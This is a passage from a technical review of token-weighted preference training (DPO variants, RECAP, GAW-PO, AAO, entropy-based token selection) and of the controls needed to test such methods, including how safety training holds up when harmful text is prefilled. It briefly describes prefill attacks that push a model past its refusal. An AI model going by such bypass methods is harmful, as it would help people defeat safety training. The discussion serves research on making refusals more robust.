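| Model | Safe answers after unsafe reasoning | Helpfulness on XSTest |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 45.1% | 90.4% |
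| Reinforcement learning only | 79.2% | 78.0% |
| RECAP | 98.7% | 91.9% |

The baseline became safer but less helpful, while RECAP improved on both measures. On a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, RECAP was again much safer than the baseline after unsafe reasoning and equally helpful on XSTest.

In tests using only the harmful requests, Peng and colleagues also varied the inserted text. Inserting unsafe reasoning for half of the requests worked best. When they inserted it for every request, the model no longer learned to start reasoning safely by itself. Longer insertions improved safety up to 500 words, but at 700 words both safety and helpfulness declined. Inserting safe reasoning gave worse results than inserting nothing. Peng and colleagues conclude that the model earned its reward by following the safe text and had no need to learn to correct itself. The inserted text therefore has to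 be something the model would handle badly without this training.

These results don't show whether the model can stop in the middle of a harmful answer. The inserted text is in the reasoning, and the model still writes its final answer from the first word. It could be choosing to respond safely at the start of that answer, and an attacker who prefilled the answer itself might bypass that choice.

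### Combining weights with new contexts

Weights and contexts can work together. If $a_k$ is the weight of an example whose refusal begins after $k$ harmful tokens, and $w_t$ is the weight of the refusal's $t$-th token, a combined loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{k} a_k \sum_{t} w_t \log \pi_\theta(r_t \mid x, h_{\le k}, r_{<t})$$

Choosing how often to sample each depth $k$ already sets its weight, $a_k$, because sampling a depth twice as often has the same average effect on the gradient as doubling its weight. In Qi and colleagues' recipe, $a_k$ is 0.5 at depth 0, 0.005 at each depth from 1 to 100, and zero at greater depths.

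The second term of Decoupled Refusal Training weights all depths equally and trains only on the first word of the refusal, which makes it a form of token selection. The method of Lyu and colleagues selects contexts instead, giving the worst of the 32 positions a weight of one and the others zero. W-DOOR varies only $w_t$, which added about two percentage points of robustness to prefilled replies on Llama. Once a model has begun to refuse, it usually continues, so reweighting tokens within the refusal can improve little.

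The depth weights $a_k$ look more promising. If refusal becomes less likely as harmful text gets longer, later positions need a stronger training signal, so the weights should rise with depth instead of being discounted. By Young's formula, raising the recovery probability to one half takes a log-odds increase of 6.9 from a base probability of 0.001, and 13.8 from one in a million. Rising weights might also cause less over-refusal, because a long harmful passage is less ambiguous than its first few words. None of these methods raises the weight with depth by design, although training on the worst position could have a similar effect if the worst positions tend to come late.

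## Testing whether the choice of tokens matters

A weighting method can beat DPO even if it emphasizes the wrong tokens. Its weights may have changed the size of the updates, how closely the model is held to the reference model, or the length of the model's answers, and any of these can raise a benchmark score. Few papers on token weights include the comparisons needed to distinguish these explanations.

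### Four controls

If a rule's weights average 0.5 in both responses, part of its effect is the same as halving $\beta$. If the rule lowers the weights only in the rejected response, training places relatively more emphasis on raising the probability of the chosen one. Weights that decline along the response, as in D²PO, can also change the length of the trained model's answers, and judges often prefer longer ones.

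| Control | What it holds constant | What a remaining gain shows |
|---|---|---|
| The same weight for every token, equal to the method's average | Average weight | Varying the weights helps |
| The method's weights, shuffled among the tokens of each response | Average and spread of the weights | Matching weights to particular tokens helps |
| Weights drawn at random | Average weight, and the spread if the draw copies it | Much the same as shuffling, if the spread matches |
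| Plain DPO with its own best $\beta$ and learning rate | Model and data | The method beats well-tuned DPO |

Shuffling is the strictest test of token choice. For alignment depth, it would also help to swap weights between tokens at the same position in different responses. This keeps the average weight at each position unchanged, so it shows whether the tokens themselves matter or only their positions.

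Retuning the learning rate is easy to skip, but it can account for much of an apparent gain. *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (2026) compared changes to GRPO using equal compute. Training on prompts that the model should solve about half the time raised accuracy by 1.7 points on one small Qwen model and 0.8 on another. Standard GRPO with twice the initial learning rate came within half a point of those gains. The paper also tried replacing training runs with a per-token gradient measurement on a single batch, which takes less compute. The measurement ranked the rewards correctly but overestimated the effect of each by one to two points, about the size of the gains it was meant to detect.

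### When the chosen response becomes less likely

The DPO loss depends only on the gap between the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses, so it can fall while both become less likely. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "likelihood displacement" for a fall in the chosen responses' average log-probability. When both responses become less likely, the lost probability moves to other responses, which may be worse than either.

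This can happen with one prompt and one-token responses. If training could adjust each logit separately, DPO would raise the logit of the chosen token, lower that of the rejected one and leave the others alone, so the chosen token would always gain. But in a real model every logit depends on the same hidden state $h$. The logit of token $v$ is the inner product $W_v \cdot h$, where $W_v$ is a vector that belongs to the token. DPO moves $h$ in the direction $W_{\text{chosen}} - W_{\text{rejected}}$, which changes the logit of every token $v$ in proportion to

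$$W_v \cdot (W_{\text{chosen}} - W_{\text{rejected}})$$

In a toy version, each word's vector is a single number that measures how affirmative the word is: −2 for "Never", −1 for "No" and 1 for "Yes". Training the model to prefer "No" over "Never" moves $h$ in the direction −1 − (−2) = 1. A step of size one lowers the logit of "Never" by 2, lowers that of "No" by 1 and raises that of "Yes" by 1. This makes "No" more likely relative to "Never", as the loss requires, but also makes "Yes" more likely relative to both.

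Razin and colleagues observed this in real models. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" over "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, averaged over ten runs with different prompts. Variants of "Yes" were among the tokens whose probability rose most.

For longer responses, their theory links displacement to the similarity of the hidden states along the two responses. If $H^w$ and $H^l$ are the sums of the hidden states from which the model predicts the chosen and rejected tokens, their score is

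$$\text{CHES} = H^w \cdot H^l - \|H^w\|^2$$

In one experiment, models were trained on groups of 512 preference pairs, with scores that differed between groups. The higher a group's scores, the more probability its chosen responses lost. The number of edits needed to turn one response in a pair into the other did not predict this drop.

The consequences can be serious in safety training. To train Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe prompts, Razin and colleagues had each model write two answers per prompt, marked refusals as better than non-refusals, and trained on the pairs with DPO. For more than 70% of the prompts, both answers were refusals, so a reward model chose between them. After training, Gemma's refusal rate fell from 80.5% to 54.8%, and Llama's from 74.4% to 33.4%.

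Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores prevented the drop. Adding an SFT term for the chosen response also prevented it, but raised refusal rates less. Both remedies treat each response as a whole. Token weights can instead penalise only the parts of the rejected response that the chosen one doesn't need.

### Words that appear in both responses

Li, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Ambiguity Awareness Optimization*, focus on words that the two responses have in common. DPO raises the probability of such a word in one context and lowers it in the other, and the two gradients can largely cancel. Their method, AAO, gives each token a similarity score $S$ between 0 and 1, based on its closest match in the other response. Two thresholds, $a > b$, then determine the weight:

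$$w = \begin{cases} (1-S)^2 & S > a \\ 1 & b \le S \le a \\ 1+S & S < b \end{cases}$$

The printed formula for $S$ has an error. It rescales each token's similarities by that token's own minimum and maximum, so the closest match always scores 1 and every weight would be zero. The accompanying text describes rescaling over all pairs of tokens from the two responses, which would avoid this problem.

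Li, Yin and colleagues included a run with random token weights. The results below are for training that started from the base version of Llama-3.1-8B. The last row gives the share of replies to harmful requests that Llama Guard judged harmless.

| | DPO | Random weights | AAO |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, raw win rate | 31.3% | 34.0% | 40.2% |
| AlpacaEval 2, corrected for length | 22.5% | 19.1% | 28.4% |
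| Arena-Hard | 26.0% | 25.4% | 41.0% |
| Harmless replies | 83.1% | 83.4% | 91.3% |

Random weights gave a higher raw win rate than DPO but a lower one after the length correction. This suggests that they mainly made the answers longer.

AAO did much better than random weights here. But on the instruction-tuned Llama, the harmless share was 96.1% with DPO, 97.3% with random weights and 98.4% with AAO, so random weights produced about half of the safety gain. AAO also adds a loss that raises the log-probability of the chosen response, partly to train the small network that sets the thresholds. If that gradient reaches the main model, it acts as an SFT term, and Razin and colleagues found that such a term prevents the fall in refusal rates. AAO's advantage over random weights may therefore not come from its weights alone.

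On safety data, the similarity score could pick the wrong words. It uses the model's input embeddings, which represent a word the same way in every context. A refusal often repeats the request, as in "I can't help you build a bomb". AAO would then give "build" and "bomb" low weights in the harmful answer, although they are among the most important words for DPO to suppress there.

### Comparing gradients instead of words

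In October 2026, Dutulescu, Ruseti and colleagues (2026), in *GAW-PO*, proposed a way to take context into account. Lowering the log-probability of a rejected token moves the parameters against its gradient $g_t$. If $g_t$ points in a similar direction to the gradient of the chosen response, the same step makes the chosen response less likely. The score measures this overlap with an inner product:

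$$s_t = \max\bigl(g_t \cdot g^+_{\text{pair}},\; g_t \cdot g^+_{\text{all}}\bigr)$$

The vector $g^+_{\text{pair}}$ comes from the chosen response in the same pair, and $g^+_{\text{all}}$ is the average over all chosen responses in the dataset. To build $g^+_{\text{pair}}$, Dutulescu and colleagues divide each chosen token's gradient by $2(1-p)$, so that a few surprising tokens don't dominate. These are the inverse-norm weights, but here they are used only to compute the score, not in the training loss.

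The rejected token's weight is

$$w_t = \sigma\!\left(-\frac{s_t}{\max_u |s_u|}\right)$$

where the maximum is over the tokens of the same response. Chosen tokens keep a weight of one. If a rejected response has three tokens with scores of 4, 1 and −2, their weights are 0.27, 0.44 and 0.62. The first overlaps most with the chosen response and gets the smallest penalty.

The formula keeps every weight between 0.27 and 0.73, a narrower range than the 0 to 1 that Dutulescu and colleagues describe, because dividing by the largest score leaves a number between −1 and 1. GAW-PO therefore reduces the penalty on every rejected token by at least a quarter, and no token in a response can have more than about 2.7 times the weight of another.

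Computing full gradients for every token would take too much compute, so Dutulescu and colleagues compute them for a small set of added parameters. They use a form of differentiation that gives the inner products for a whole response in one pass. Scoring about 209,000 pairs took 63 GPU-hours, compared with 40 for a training run, but the scores can be reused.

They trained the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model for one epoch with each method and averaged accuracy over 11 benchmarks in mathematics, reasoning, coding and question answering. TIS-DPO computes token weights from two contrasting models, and TI-DPO computes them by combining gradient sensitivity with a bell curve over token positions.

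| Method | Average accuracy | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 39.86% | – |
| DPO | 41.02% | 0.000002 |
| TIS-DPO | 41.34% | 0.000002 |
| TI-DPO | 40.91% | 0.000005 |
| AAO | 40.52% | 0.000002 |
| GAW-PO | 41.99% | 0.00001 |

GAW-PO came first, but with a learning rate five times that of DPO. In a separate experiment, Dutulescu and colleagues trained models with both methods at the higher rate and varied $\beta$. The two methods performed similarly when $\beta$ was large, and DPO did best with $\beta$ around 0.02, rather than the 0.1 used in the table. The higher learning rate may therefore explain much of GAW-PO's lead of 0.97 points. Two of the eleven benchmarks account for almost three quarters of that lead, and on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, GAW-PO scored 3.5 points below DPO.

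AAO scored lower than DPO in this comparison. Dutulescu and colleagues fixed AAO's thresholds instead of learning them, so they presumably trained it without the extra loss. The result is consistent with the suspicion that the extra loss had helped AAO earlier, but the models, data and benchmarks also differed.

### How much a smaller penalty explains

The larger difference appeared at $\beta = 0.002$, a value that lets the model move very far from the reference. The gap between the two summed log-ratios must grow 50 times as large as at $\beta = 0.1$ before a pair's gradient fades, so training pushes the rejected response down for much longer. Plain DPO lost almost all its performance at this setting, while GAW-PO reached 47.82%, its best result with this version of the score.

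Dutulescu and colleagues then replaced the GAW-PO weights with two controls. One gave every rejected token the average GAW-PO weight, 0.489, and the other gave each a random weight between 0 and 1.

| Weights on rejected tokens | All 11 benchmarks | HumanEval+ | Average of the other ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAW-PO | 47.82% | 75.35% | 45.07% |
| Uniform | 45.73% | 62.40% | 44.07% |
| Random | 44.46% | 53.88% | 43.51% |

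Uniform weights, which treat every token the same, scored only 2.09 points below GAW-PO. They prevented the collapse and achieved about three quarters of GAW-PO's improvement over the starting model.

The algebra shows why a smaller penalty helps. Let $r^w$ and $r^l$ be the summed log-ratios of the chosen and rejected responses, and give every rejected token the weight $c$. The margin is then

$$\beta\,(r^w - c\,r^l) = c\beta\,(r^w - r^l) + (1-c)\beta\,r^w$$

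The first part is plain DPO with a smaller $\beta$. The second rewards raising the likelihood of the chosen response, whatever happens to the rejected one. If training lowers the chosen log-ratio from 0 to −10 and the rejected one from 0 to −20, the plain DPO margin rises from 0 to $10\beta$, but with $c = 0.489$ the margin falls to about $-0.2\beta$. Uniform attenuation therefore removes much of the incentive for likelihood displacement.

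The remaining advantage over uniform weights is some evidence that the choice of tokens matters, but more than half of it comes from HumanEval+. Over the other ten benchmarks, the advantage is 1.0 point. The HumanEval+ result also depends on how the gradient-overlap score is computed. A variant that replaced the dataset-wide average gradient with two cluster averages scored 63.0%, about the same as uniform weights, while a variant with four clusters scored 75.6%.

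The comparison with random weights probably exaggerates the value of choosing the right tokens. Random weights between 0 and 1 vary more than GAW-PO's weights, which are confined to 0.27–0.73, so the random run had noisier training as well as uninformative weights. Shuffling GAW-PO's weights would fix this without extra compute, since they are already on disk. Dutulescu and colleagues also kept the learning rate fixed, so plain DPO might have worked at $\beta = 0.002$ with a lower one.

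### Random subsets in reinforcement learning

Research on reasoning models has gone further with this kind of test. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, trained Qwen3 base models on maths problems with DAPO, a variant of GRPO. They computed the gradient only at the 20% of positions in each batch where the model was least certain of the next token, as measured by entropy:

$$H_t = -\sum_v p_v \log p_v$$

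These positions often held words like "however", "suppose" or "wait", where a solution can change direction. The table gives average accuracy on six maths benchmarks.

| Model | All tokens | Top 20% by entropy | Change in response length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 66.6% | 70.7% | +24% |
| Qwen3-14B | 61.4% | 64.4% | +61% |
| Qwen3-8B | 53.7% | 54.2% | +37% |

The larger models improved, but all three also wrote much longer solutions, and more reasoning alone can raise accuracy. Training on the other 80% of tokens worked badly, which shows that the uncertain positions are useful. But a random fifth of the tokens would include some of those positions, so this result doesn't show that training on only the uncertain ones is better.

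*Not all tokens are needed(NAT)* (2026) explains why a random subset of tokens is a strong baseline. If training keeps each token with probability $q$ and multiplies the kept tokens' loss terms by $1/q$, the gradient is noisier but has the same average as with all tokens. With $q = 0.2$, for example, each token is kept a fifth of the time and counts five times as much when it is kept.

In *Not All Tokens Learn Alike*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested whether the choice of tokens matters when training Qwen3-8B. In a preliminary experiment, training on a random 20% of tokens gave 42.6% accuracy, compared with 43.6% for training on all tokens. Their main experiments compared several ways to choose the 20%, including one based on attention entropy, which is low when a token attends to a few earlier positions and high when its attention is spread over many.

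| Tokens used | Average on four maths benchmarks |
|---|---|
| All | 34.4% ± 0.5 |
| Random 20% | 33.7% ± 0.7 |
| 20% with the highest next-token entropy | 34.4% ± 1.1 |
| 20% with the lowest attention entropy | 31.7% ± 0.4 |
| 20% with the highest attention entropy | 22.1% ± 10.6 |
| All, with weights based on attention entropy | 37.2% ± 0.8 |

Wang and colleagues' rule beat the random subset by 0.7 points, which is less than the variation between runs. They also found only a small gain on the 8B model, so this result doesn't rule out a real advantage on larger models. Training on the tokens with the highest attention entropy collapsed in five of eight runs. The other three runs did well on the hardest problems, but a comparison that leaves out the failed runs is weak evidence of how well the method works.

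The weighted version in the last row favours tokens with low attention entropy at first and shifts to those with high entropy later. The reverse order averaged 36.9%, nearly as high. A fixed preference for low entropy gave 34.3%, and a fixed preference for high entropy gave 35.8%. Changing the weights over time therefore seems to matter more than which tokens come first. The weights may also change the total size of the update during training, because the loss still divides by the number of all tokens. Giving every token the same weight, with that weight following the same average over time, would test whether this explains the gain.

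Li, Wu and colleagues also controlled for position. Training on only the first 20% of each response almost completely failed. Training on only the last 20% worked better, but still much worse than training on the full response. This is very different from general preference data, where training on the first half of a response was enough.

### Surprise relative to uncertainty

Entropy describes the whole next-token distribution, while a token's probability describes the word the model actually wrote. Lv, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Tokens Matter?*, combine them in the Relative Surprisal Index:

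$$\text{RSI}_t = 1 + \frac{\log p_t}{H_t}$$

The index is zero when the token is as surprising as the model's average choice at that position. It approaches one for very predictable tokens and is negative for tokens more surprising than average. If a model gives a probability of 0.8 to "Sure" and 0.2 to "I", the entropy is 0.50 and the index is 0.55 for "Sure" and −2.2 for "I".

Lv and colleagues keep tokens between −6 and an upper limit that depends on the model. The next table shows average accuracy on problems from two maths competitions.

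| Training | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, all tokens | 12.2% | 18.5% | 29.1% |
| Top 20% by entropy | 11.6% | 17.9% | 29.9% |
| Index within the chosen limits | 14.3% | 21.8% | 31.2% |
| Index with the other models' limits | 12.6–12.7% | 19.3–19.5% | 29.1–30.1% |

The top-20% rule scored lower than ordinary GRPO on the two smaller models. The new index beat both methods, but its gains of two to three points depend on an upper limit chosen for each model. With the limits that worked best for the other two models, the gains shrink to between 0.1 and 1.1 points. The experiments used a single random seed, so gains of that size could be chance, and they did not include a random subset of tokens for comparison.

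### Using these tests on safety training

The controls transfer directly to safety training, but the finding that a random 20% of tokens is nearly enough may not. That result depends on having many tokens with similar information, and the effective token count makes this precise. If all token gradients in a response point the same way, keeping each token with probability $q$ and rescaling gives the summed gradient a relative standard deviation of

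$$\sqrt{\frac{1-q}{q\,N_{\text{eff}}}}$$

For $q = 0.2$ this is $2/\sqrt{N_{\text{eff}}}$. The error is about 4% for a maths solution with an effective count of 2,000, 50% for the 325-token refusal (count of 16), and about 130% for the six-token refusal (count of 2.4). Larger batches average some of this out, but a random subset is a much poorer substitute when a few tokens supply most of the gradient. In Yoon and colleagues' preference training, random selection did lower scores by three to four points.

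Rescaled random selection also leaves the average gradient at every position unchanged. It can save computation, but it can't spread alignment over a response.

The selection rules could harm recovery training. In the earlier example, after "Sure, here is", a model gives "a" a probability of 0.90, "the" 0.08 and the refusal token "I" 0.0001. If a single other token has the remaining 2%, the index for "I" is about −23. Lv and colleagues' lower limit of −6 would remove "I" as an outlier, even though training has to make it more likely. A rule based on next-token entropy could also miss it, because the model is fairly confident at that position.

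Higher maths or coding scores also don't show that a model can break off a harmful reply it has started. Dutulescu and colleagues ran no safety tests, and Li, Yin and colleagues tested AAO without prefilled text. GAW-PO might still help with pairs in which both responses are refusals, since it shrinks the penalty on tokens that the refusals share. But it keeps at least 27% of the penalty on every token, even if the two refusals are nearly identical, and it is unknown whether that reduction would have prevented the drop in Llama's refusal rate.

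W-DOOR would be a good method for trying the shuffled control, because it already has results on prefilled replies. The model would be trained three times on the same augmented data: once with the original weights, once with those weights shuffled within each refusal, and once with a uniform weight equal to their average. The test would need far more requests than the 270 or fewer that Zhao et al. had. An 80% chance of detecting a drop like theirs on Llama, from 5.5% to 3.4%, at the usual 5% significance level would require about 1,500 requests per model, if each model is tested on a separate sample.
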